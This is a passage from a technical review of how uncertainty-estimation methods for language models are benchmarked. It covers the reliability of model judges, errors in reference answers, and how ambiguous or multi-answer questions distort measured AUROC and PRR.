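A model judge compares meanings, as a person would, so it makes fewer errors than ROUGE when an answer contains extra words or happens to share words with the reference. It also agrees with human annotators partly because most judge prompts call for the same narrow comparison with the reference that Santilli and colleagues asked their annotators to make.

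Good graders usually keep the best uncertainty method near the top of the ranking, though not always first. For each of their twelve combinations of model and question set, Ilia and Aziz took the method that was best under human labels and averaged its rank over graders of similar quality. Its average rank was between 1.0 and 2.3 with good graders, which usually included the model judges, and between 1.2 and 6.4 with bad ones.

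The wording of the prompt affects how reliable a judge is. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) prompts its judge only to compare the answer with the reference. A judge that relied on its own knowledge could accept a popular misconception that it shares with the model under test. The paper also uses two judges, Qwen2.5-32B to label the training data and Llama-3.1-70B to label the test data. This keeps a trained probe from scoring well by learning one judge's mistakes, but only to the extent that the two judges' mistakes differ.

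Using one model both to grade answers and to produce uncertainty scores carries a similar risk of shared mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate a method's AUROC, although they expect the effect to be limited because judges make few mistakes. In Ilia and Aziz's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions, rated its own answers and served as one of the judges. It counted as a good grader of its own TriviaQA answers, but that doesn't show whether its few mistakes favoured its own confidence scores.

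Judges also disagree with each other. Ielanskyi and colleagues used 16 judge configurations, combining six models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with two prompts and two sampling temperatures. Judges of similar size tended to agree. Temperature had a fairly small effect, but the prompt had a large one, even though the two prompts differed by only a few words. With one prompt, the judge decides whether the proposed answer means the same as the reference answer, while with the other it is given the reference answer as an example and decides whether the proposed answer is correct.

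The evidence on AlignScore is mixed. It did well against the human labels of Santilli and colleagues, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked uncertainty methods differently from all the other graders. They used its default settings and suspect that some adjustment would help.

### How a judge with 95% agreement can mislead

Papers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even high agreement guarantees little. They consider a different use of judges, ranking models by accuracy. If a judge grades a share *r* of the answers correctly, its mistakes could all go in one direction, making the measured accuracy too high or too low by 1 − *r*. The mistakes could raise one model's score and lower another's, so the ranking is guaranteed only when the true accuracies differ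 by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is ten percentage points for a judge with 95% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a point or two, and ranking those reliably would take more than 99% agreement.

This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also describe a fairly natural situation in which the ranking reverses. Suppose a judge answers two-option questions, gets 80% right, and grades other models by whether they agree with its answers. Two better models are right wherever the judge is right, and their true accuracies are 90% and 95%. The first repeats the judge's mistake on 10% of the questions, so it agrees with the judge on 90%. The second repeats it on only 5%, so it agrees on 85% and gets a lower score.

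A judge with a correct reference answer has an easier job, so a full reversal of this kind is unlikely in a trivia benchmark. But AUROC has its own version of the problem, and it can be severe when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the judge's only mistakes are to mark five of the right ones wrong. Its agreement is 95%, but a third of the 15 answers it marks wrong are right. Now take two uncertainty methods that each have an AUROC of 0.80 on the other 95 answers and differ only in how they score those five:

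| Scores for the five misgraded answers | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most certain of all | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Most uncertain of all | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The better method looks nearly useless and the worse one excellent. Real mistakes rarely correlate this strongly with the scores, but an agreement figure can't be used to tell whether they do.

### What a sample of human labels can fix

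Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a judge inside the uncertainty benchmark. People label a sample of the answers, and the researchers compute each uncertainty method's AUROC under both the human labels and the judge's labels, then compare the two rankings of the methods. In their experiments, about 100 labels per combination of model and question set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. The result applies only to the questions, models, uncertainty methods and metric in the test, so Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to use a judge that another paper validated in a different setting.

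A hundred labels are too few to rank methods that perform similarly. With 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Human labels also contain some error. The two annotators, who also wrote the paper, agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA answers but only 0.75 on answers to ambiguous questions.

Human labels can also be used to correct a judge's figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for accuracy, using a human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones. In one of its examples, the judge passes 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% then gets a measured accuracy of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, while a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 84%. Once the two rates are known, the same equation can be solved for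 the true accuracy.

The judge's error rates may differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of rates to several models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. Each model therefore needs its own labelled sample. The correction also recovers only an average and doesn't identify the misgraded answers, while AUROC depends on those answers' uncertainty scores. Inverting the formula for random errors would correct AUROC only if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the scores, and that assumption is in doubt.

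Judges can replace only part of the human labelling. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction method can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. A judge that compares short answers with trusted references may well be accurate enough that this limit doesn't apply, but on hard questions without such references, a judge is much less likely to be more accurate than the newest models.

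### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using many judges instead of one, where a judge is a model with a particular prompt and temperature. Each judge grades every answer, and the researchers compute an uncertainty method's AUROC from that judge's grades alone, keeping the uncertainty scores fixed. They then report the mean AUROC across judges. This makes it harder to pick a judge that happens to favour a particular method.

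Averaging the labels first, for example by majority vote, gives a different result. In this small example, three judges each make one mistake, on three different answers:

| Uncertainty score | Truth | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0.3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
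| 0.4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **AUROC** | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method is flawless, so its true AUROC is 1, but the AUROCs computed from each of the three judges' labels average 0.89. Taking the majority vote of the judges corrects each mistake and gives the true AUROC.

The same happens with larger samples if the judges' mistakes are random and independent. In the earlier example, where half of the answers were right and the grader flipped a tenth of the labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 fell to 0.74. Averaging the AUROCs of many such judges leaves it at 0.74. A majority of three judges is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which raises the measured AUROC to 0.78. Similarly, according to an appendix to the paper, rounding the average label recovers the truth when mistakes are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. The proposed procedure does have the advantage of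 producing a separate AUROC for each judge, so readers can see how much the result depends on the judge. Researchers could easily report both these AUROCs and the one based on majority labels.

With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. That is as large as many of the differences between methods, although a comparison between two methods may be less noisy because a harsh judge can lower both AUROCs at once. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. The extra judges were cheap because most of their replies were two or three tokens long. All the grading took fewer than 40 million tokens and cost about $40, while generating the answers and computing the uncertainty scores took around 600 GPU-hours.

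These figures measure how much the result depends on which judges are drawn from the pool, not how far the pool's average is from the AUROC under human labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 judge calls per answer and computed an AUROC for each call. They then drew *n* of those AUROCs at random, with replacement, and averaged them. The standard deviation of such an average is always the single-judge value divided by √*n*, so using four judges halves it whether or not they make the same mistakes. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, such as marking the same correct answers wrong.

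Judges do share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the formula is:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The nine judges in the paper had an average correlation of 0.391 with one another, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be errors in the reference labels, since a wrong label would make correct judges appear wrong.

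Choosing more varied judges may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither panel compared short answers with reference answers, so the correlations between judges' errors in an uncertainty benchmark may be higher or lower. Still, agreement among all the judges on a panel is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

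### Exact graders

Some tasks can be graded by a fixed computation, and Ielanskyi and colleagues used two of them. In BigCodeBench, the model writes Python code, which counts as right only if it passes every unit test for the problem. In COLLIE, the model writes text that must satisfy constraints a program can check, such as a required number of words. This kind of grading always gives the same output the same mark, and no one has to choose a judge, a prompt or a threshold.

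Because these labels are exact, they can also be used to test model judges. On COLLIE, most judges' labels produced a different ranking of uncertainty methods from the exact grader's. COLLIE's constraints come from existing passages, so a solution always exists, and the original passage serves as the reference. But a valid answer can be about something else. If the task is to write a sentence of exactly twelve words, a sentence about the weather and one about chess can both be right. A judge that checks whether the answer means the same as the reference will therefore mark most valid answers wrong.

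The prompt that presents the reference as an example avoids this mistake, but it requires the judge to compute whether an answer meets the constraints rather than compare meanings. Only the largest judges with this prompt produced rankings that correlated with the exact ranking. Trivia answers don't have this problem, so judges may label them more reliably, but the result shows that a judge prompt that works on one task can fail on another.

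Exact graders can still mislabel answers. For example, a faulty program can pass if the tests miss the fault. Switching to an exact grader can also mean changing the task, such as from trivia to code, and the best method for code may not be the best for trivia. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that Eigenscore and the sequence probability of the greedy answer (the one formed by always taking the most probable token) did well on code, where outputs are long.

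### When the reference answer is wrong

Graders that compare an answer with a reference depend on the reference being right. When the reference is wrong, a correct, confident answer gets a low uncertainty score and a grade of "wrong". The benchmark counts this as a confident mistake, which an uncertainty method should detect. On such questions, a method could improve its AUROC only by assigning more uncertainty to a correct answer.

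A few wrong reference answers can badly distort a benchmark's results when the model is accurate. If 5% of the references are wrong, and the model answers 95% of the questions correctly whether or not the reference is right, then out of 100 answers, about five are wrong and nearly five more are right but marked wrong. Even a flawless uncertainty method, one that always gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones, can't separate these mislabelled answers from the other right answers. Its measured AUROC would be about 0.76 instead of 1.

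TriviaQA, one of the most common datasets in this field, contains such errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". Another asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The correct answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers are "Sutherland" and several names for the Scottish county. A third asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using disagreement among judges to find and exclude such questions.

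In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the listed one. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, and corrected the listed answer where that was the only error.

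| Benchmarks | Questions sampled | Removed | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (six sets) | 1,312 | 76 | 7 |
| Logic (three sets) | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Tables (TabFact) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Reading (SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA, DROP) | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Pronouns (Winograd) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Images (VQA v2.0) | 600 | 352 | Not counted |

One maths problem gives the number of stalls as ten and later as twenty. In SQuAD2.0, a crowd worker changed "is" to "isn't" to make a question unanswerable, so it asks what the gender income inequality in Bahrain isn't. The counts of faulty questions are lower bounds, because the procedure misses any faulty question for which all the models give the listed answer.

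For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures came from faulty labels or questions. Cleaning also exposed real failures that had been hard to distinguish from these errors. On most of the cleaned sets, none of the models, which were current in January 2025, got every question right. Most of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, gave the wrong answer when asked what "it" refers to in a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". When asked which of two events happened second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. Agreement between samples can't reveal consistent mistakes like these, so it helps to know that they are real and not labelling errors.

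Disagreement with models helps find suspect labels, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference. An automated checker with search access examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%), rejected 653 flags as false alarms, and left 107 in neither group. The 23.8% is not the benchmarks' overall error rate, because only flagged questions were checked, and it depends on the checker's accuracy.

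Deleting every flagged question would have removed almost three sound questions for each confirmed error. Most models get those sound questions wrong, so an uncertainty benchmark would lose some of its best examples of shared misconceptions. Checking each flagged question takes more work but keeps the sound ones.

Removing ambiguous questions has a similar drawback, because a benchmark of uncertainty also needs questions on which a model should be unsure. Vendrow and colleagues had good reason to remove them, though, because they wanted every remaining error to be the model's fault.

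## What happens when a question is ambiguous or has several right answers?

Most uncertainty benchmarks use questions with a single right answer, although users also ask many open-ended and ambiguous ones. Single-answer questions are the easiest to grade because each needs only one reference answer, while a question with many right answers needs a complete list. People who clean datasets also tend to remove ambiguous questions, as Vendrow and colleagues did.

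Leaving out questions that are ambiguous or have several right answers makes a benchmark favour methods that measure agreement between sampled answers. If a question has only one right answer, two samples that disagree can't both be right, so disagreement always means the model gives some probability to a wrong answer. If it has several, samples may disagree even though all of them are right.

Suppose a well-informed model gets the earlier request for a desert animal ten times and answers "camel" four times, "fennec fox" three times and "scorpion" three times. The semantic entropy is 1.09. It is also 1.09 if the model is asked for the function of an obscure protein and invents three functions in the same proportions, even though the animals are all correct answers and the functions are all wrong. In a benchmark with both kinds of question, semantic entropy would lose credit for the animal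 answers, because many wrong answers to other questions would have lower entropy.

Sequence probability has the same problem. Goloburda and colleagues point out that a model that divides its probability equally among *N* right answers gives each of them only 1/*N*. If a question asks for a desert animal and has twenty right answers, each gets a probability of 0.05, even though the model always answers correctly.

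### AmbigQA and MAQA

AmbigQA (Min and colleagues, 2020) is one of the two datasets usually used as starting points for studying ambiguity. It is based on NQ-Open, and for each question with several plausible readings, it provides a rewritten question for every reading and its answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, to which "dyslexia" and "anagram" are both valid answers. Researchers can also use AmbigQA without grading answers. For example, *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores are higher for AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than for its unambiguous ones.

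MAQA (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025) contains questions with several right answers, such as the three components of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). Goloburda and colleagues call having several right answers *output variability* and distinguish it from *input ambiguity*, where the question's wording is unclear.

According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the MAQA experiments found that entropy and agreement between responses still worked well when questions had several right answers, while verbalised confidence got worse. This seems to contradict the desert example, but MAQA asks for all the answers at once. A model that knows the whole list should give the same list every time, so disagreement between its responses again suggests that it doesn't know the answers.

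### Comparing a model with a distribution of answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) adapted both datasets so that the model names only one answer and each valid answer has a probability. The new versions are MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the questions to ask for a single answer ("What is one essential component of the fire triangle?") and chose a keyword for each. The researchers then searched 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and a candidate answer, and Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the relevant fact. An answer's probability is its share of the confirmed passages. When the question asked for one princess in *Frozen*, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, so their probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. After the researchers dropped questions with at least one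 unsupported answer, MAQA\* had 468 questions and AmbigQA\* had 2,553.

Call this reference distribution *p*\* and the distribution of the model's own answers *p*. Tomov and colleagues estimate *p* from 30 samples, grouped by meaning. They then split the model's total uncertainty in two:

cross-entropy(*p*\*, *p*) = entropy(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

The entropy of *p*\* is the aleatoric part, which depends only on how varied the right answers are. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It is the average of log(*p*\*/*p*) over answers drawn from *p*\*, and is zero only when the model's distribution equals the reference. A good uncertainty score should be high when this divergence is high.

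When there is only one right answer, the divergence is −log of the probability that the model gives it. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy is then informative about the divergence. If a model spreads its probability evenly over three answers, the right one gets at most 1/3, so the divergence is at least log 3, or 1.10. High entropy therefore guarantees a large divergence. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model could be confidently wrong. But a confident mistake adds a lot to the model's average loss (the average of −log of the probability of the right answer), so a model with a low average loss can't make many. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 and the model's entropy is below 0.33 on 80% of questions, so its top answer on those questions has a probability of at least 0.9. By their formula, that answer is right on at least 84% of them.

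Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. If *p* is split 4:3:3 over three answers, it could match *p*\* exactly, or *p*\* could put all its weight on one of the two less likely answers. Since *p* is the same in both cases, any formula that uses only *p* gives the same value for both.

Methods based on several models have the same weakness. Their usual score, mutual information, is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual models. It is high when each model is confident but they disagree. If three models are certain of camel, fennec and scorpion respectively, mutual information is at its maximum. But if the three animals are equally likely under *p*\*, the models' average distribution is exactly right.

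The proof covers only scores computed from the models' answer distributions. A method that also used the wording of the question could treat the phrase "name one" as a sign that answers will vary. The proof shows that such scores can fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

### How close to chance the results are

Tomov and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. They measured concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. Like AUROC, concordance is 0.5 when the uncertainty score is uninformative.

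Tomov and colleagues treated TriviaQA as having one right answer per question, and concordance on it ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\* and from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA\*. They describe the results on these two datasets as near-random, which is fair for MAQA\* but a little strong for AmbigQA\*. The answers in MAQA\* are also more varied, with an average entropy of 1.11 compared with 0.64 in AmbigQA\*, and performance fell as this entropy rose. For the most ambiguous questions, several methods ranked the model's errors in the wrong order. This makes sense because a model that always gives the same answer is far from *p*\* when *p*\* is nearly even.

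Larger models did better on TriviaQA but worse on MAQA\*. These are the concordance scores for semantic entropy with four sizes of Gemma 3:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

This is probably because a small model has often learned none of the right answers, so variation in its answers still indicates missing knowledge. A large model has learned more of them, so more of the variation comes from giving different right answers. If so, the problem will get worse as models improve.

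However, this test measures how well a method tracks the gap between the model's distribution and the Wikipedia counts, while the usual test measures how well it detects wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" in all 30 samples. Every answer is right, and a user who wanted the name of one princess would be satisfied, but the benchmark treats the absence of Anna as an error. Tomov and colleagues substitute a probability of 0.01 for missing answers, which makes the divergence about 0.89. On a question with one right answer, a model would get the same divergence by giving that answer a probability of only 0.41. A method with a concordance near 0.5 therefore fails to track this divergence, but it may still detect wrong answers.

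### Can the estimated distributions be trusted?

It is hard to say what would make 0.67 the correct probability for Elsa. Tomov and colleagues argue that a perfect model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text, and they use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that text. Earlier work did find that models' output probabilities correlate with such counts. But Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution as data grows. A count of passages that mention a fact is also different from a count of how often people give it as an answer. And developers train chat models further after they have learned from raw text, which changes the distribution. The instruction-tuned models in the experiment gave a single answer to most questions, and their average divergence was much higher than that of the base models. (Tasks with exact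 true probabilities avoid these difficulties.)

The counts are fairly stable across different collections of text. Tomov and colleagues repeated them on two larger collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69, was between 0.05 and 0.10. Semantic entropy's concordance for Gemma 3 12B on MAQA\* also barely changed. However, all three versions count mentions, so any error caused by counting mentions would affect them all.

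In another check, the researchers treated *p*\* as uncertain and averaged over plausible alternatives. Concordance fell further, to 0.50 for semantic entropy on MAQA\*, which they took as support for their conclusion. But noise in the target pulls a ranking metric towards 0.5 even if the scores are good, as random grading errors do with AUROC, so errors in *p*\* could explain part of the original result too.

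The 1-billion-parameter model's 0.69 on MAQA\* shows that the distributions aren't pure noise, but this is only partly reassuring about the larger models. The divergence is large whenever a model gives none of the right answers, whatever their proportions, but when a model knows all of them, the divergence depends on those proportions, which are the least reliable part of the benchmark.

AmbigQA\* probably also contains some of the labelling errors in the original AmbigQA. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) identifies questions marked as ambiguous that have only one answer as worded. One asks for the latest version of the iPhone software, and its supposed readings are the latest versions in three different years. Another asks when and where the Winter Olympics began, and the dataset treats the date and the place as answers to two readings. The paper corrects such errors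 in a curated set of 100 questions, but AmbigQA\* came before these corrections.

### Separating missing knowledge, varied answers and unclear wording

Goloburda and colleagues graded individual answers, so they did not need a reference distribution. They built 539 triplets of questions from MAQA, each containing one question per source of uncertainty. GPT-5 wrote the questions and graduate students checked them.

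One version has several right answers, and the model may give any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the single-answer version, GPT-5 picked one answer from the list and added enough detail to rule out the others. It then removed a key detail from that version to make the unclear one. In an example from GPT-5's instructions, a question about the language of the Jammu region, Dogri, becomes unclear when "that region" replaces the region's name, because India officially recognises many regional languages. GPT-5 was bad at writing unclear questions, and the students had to edit 218 of the 592 drafts and reject another 26.

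The researchers tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, with GPT-5 as the judge. For an unclear question, the judge accepted only a refusal or a response that pointed out the ambiguity or asked for clarification. Since the models almost never responded in this way, the researchers mixed the unclear questions with the single-answer ones, so that a method could get credit for giving them higher uncertainty than the correctly answered questions. These are the PRR values for four of the methods, averaged over the models:

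| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic Density measures how much of the sampled probability is on answers close in meaning to the one being evaluated. It ranked first of the 16 methods on single-answer questions but eleventh on questions with several right answers. Verbalised confidence fell from second to last, while semantic entropy rose from sixth to first. All 16 methods did worse in every other setting than on single-answer questions, so a benchmark made up of single-answer questions would overstate how well they work and could lead people to choose the wrong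 method.

The methods report too much uncertainty when a question has several right answers, for the reasons in the desert example, and correct answers become harder to distinguish from wrong ones. But they report too little uncertainty when the wording is unclear. Given unclear questions, the models asked for clarification, pointed out the problem or refused in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. They usually picked one reading and answered as though it were the only one. If a model picks the same reading every time, its samples agree and its token probabilities can be high. Answers to unclear questions had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions, so a cut-off that catches ordinary mistakes would miss many of the answers to unclear questions.

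Changing the cut-off can't fix both failures, because a stricter one rejects more right answers when they vary and a looser one lets through more unclear questions. Verbalised confidence may help with unclear wording in some models. It was the best method on unclearly worded questions for Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, with PRRs of about 0.53.

Ambiguous questions sometimes make a model's answers vary. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, uses artificial scenes in which the possible answers to each question can be listed exactly. When a question could refer to several objects with different answers, uncertainty scores based on sampling rose. The paper calls this the best case for such scores because the ambiguity is built in. Part of the rise came from answers that listed several matching objects, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effect was not clearly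 different from zero on the 50 pairs of questions without cut-off answers. Still, the results suggest that whether these scores miss ambiguity depends on whether the model picks the same reading each time.

### Did accuracy change as well?

Goloburda and colleagues describe the models' accuracy on single-answer and multiple-answer questions as comparable, but it changed by several points, and not in the same direction for every model. The change in PRR also differed greatly between models. These are the figures for sequence probability:

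| Model | Accuracy, one right answer | Accuracy, several right answers | PRR, one right answer | PRR, several right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.594 | 0.585 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.564 | 0.461 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.539 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.707 | 0.206 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.495 | 0.284 |

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, sequence probability worked about as well as before. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 account for nearly nine tenths of the fall in the average. This fits the results for the four sizes of Gemma, since a model that can give more of the right answers can vary its answers more without being wrong.

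Labelling errors may also contribute. The two strongest models unexpectedly became less accurate when they could choose among several answers, perhaps because the single-answer questions contain extra clues. But the judge also marked an answer wrong if it was missing from MAQA's list, and the students checked that the listed answers fitted the question, not that the list was complete. A strong model is more likely to give a right answer that the list lacks, and the benchmark would then count a confident right answer as a confident mistake. The judge's agreement with human graders (99.3% on these questions) can't rule this out, because the humans followed the same guidelines. The judge marked only 44 of GPT-4.1's answers and 83 of Llama-3.3-70B's as wrong, so checking them by hand would settle the question.

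When unclear questions were added, the PRR of sequence probability fell for all five models, by between 0.07 and 0.23, so this result doesn't depend on only two of them. But adding these questions also changed the error rate drastically. GPT-4.1 got 95% of the single-answer questions right and none of the unclear ones, so its accuracy on the mixture was 47%. The fall in PRR therefore reflects both the unclear wording and the large change in the share of wrong answers.

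### Does separating out ambiguity help predict errors?

If uncertainty scores mix a question's ambiguity with the model's lack of knowledge, an error predictor should improve when it also receives information about which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this with six uncertainty scores. Their baseline is a small neural network that predicts from one or more of the scores whether an answer is wrong. One variant uses two such networks, one specialised in ambiguous questions and the other in unambiguous ones. The dataset's own ambiguity label can determine which network is used. If a classifier provides the label instead, the two networks' predictions are weighted by the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous.

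Their results support the idea that ambiguity makes errors harder to predict, but they are much less bleak than those of Tomov and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, the semantic entropy baseline had a PRR of 0.677 on unambiguous questions and 0.463 on ambiguous ones, which is still well above chance. The results probably differ from those on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* partly because any valid answer counts as right here, and the model doesn't have to give the valid answers in particular proportions.

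Adding ambiguity labels improved most of the predictors. These are the PRR values for Qwen3-14B with the two specialised networks. MI measures how much a model's answer changes when the prompt suggests a different one.

| Dataset | Scores used | No ambiguity label | Classifier's label | Dataset's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
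| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | MI | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large for weak scores and small when the network already has all six scores. The classifier's labels also often help more than the dataset's own, which is suspicious. For MI on TriviaQA, the dataset's labels made no real difference, while the classifier's nearly tripled the PRR. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier gives a probability, which is more informative than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the classifier's output contains information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity, since it is computed from other features of the model's responses. A fair test would give the baseline those same features.

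The ambiguity labels for TriviaQA are doubtful. They come from a Qwen model, and although the paper reports that about 16% of TriviaQA is ambiguous, its accuracy figures for ambiguous and unambiguous questions imply that nearly half of the validation questions are labelled ambiguous. The researchers also chose their training settings using the same validation questions on which they report results, which they acknowledge may make the scores too high. Knowing about ambiguity probably helps a little, but the larger gains can't be confidently attributed to it.

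### Is ambiguity a property of the question or of the model?

These experiments label each question as ambiguous or not, regardless of the model. Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity also depends on which answers the model has learned. For example, the snake in *The Jungle Book* was voiced by Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned both answers has to choose between them when asked who voiced the snake, while a model that has learned only the 2016 answer does not. Tang and colleagues call the number of valid answers *world ambiguity* and the number that a given model can produce *model ambiguity*.

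Model ambiguity was measured by asking each model the clarified version of a question ten times and counting an answer as known if the model gave it at least nine times. Larger models knew more of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions, but even the strongest fell well short of knowing them all. This supports the explanation that the results with Gemma arose because larger models have more right answers to spread their probability over. Low uncertainty on an unclear question may therefore mean that the model knows only one reading, or that it knows another but does not take it into account. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a model knew at least two valid answers.

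Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, want a measure of ambiguity that depends on the question and not on what the model knows. Earlier methods generate several clarified versions of a question, have a model answer each one, and measure how much the answers differ. When Nahum and colleagues kept the clarified versions fixed and changed only the answering model, smaller models were worse at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions on AmbigQA, by up to 4.2 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). A model that can't tell the two *Jungle Book* films apart may answer both clarified questions with the same name, which hides the ambiguity.

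Their alternative groups the clarified versions by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, without using answers. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC from 60.85 to 63.34 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. On AmbigQA alone, the best versions of the two approaches were almost equal (66.97 against 66.72). The method still depends on a model to generate the possible readings, and it doesn't apply to the desert question, which has a single reading and many right answers. An AUROC of 63 is also too low to sort questions reliably.

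The two definitions of ambiguity lead to different labels for the same behaviour. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should ask for clarification only if it knows at least two valid answers. Under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", which would mislead a user who meant the 1967 film. The model might have been able to notice that the question doesn't specify a film, even without knowing who voiced the snake in the 1967 version. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. Those readings also matter when deciding whether to ask the user a question, but the number of right answers the model knows is more relevant to judging whether a spread of answers reflects ignorance.

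## Can a benchmark know how uncertain a model ought to be?

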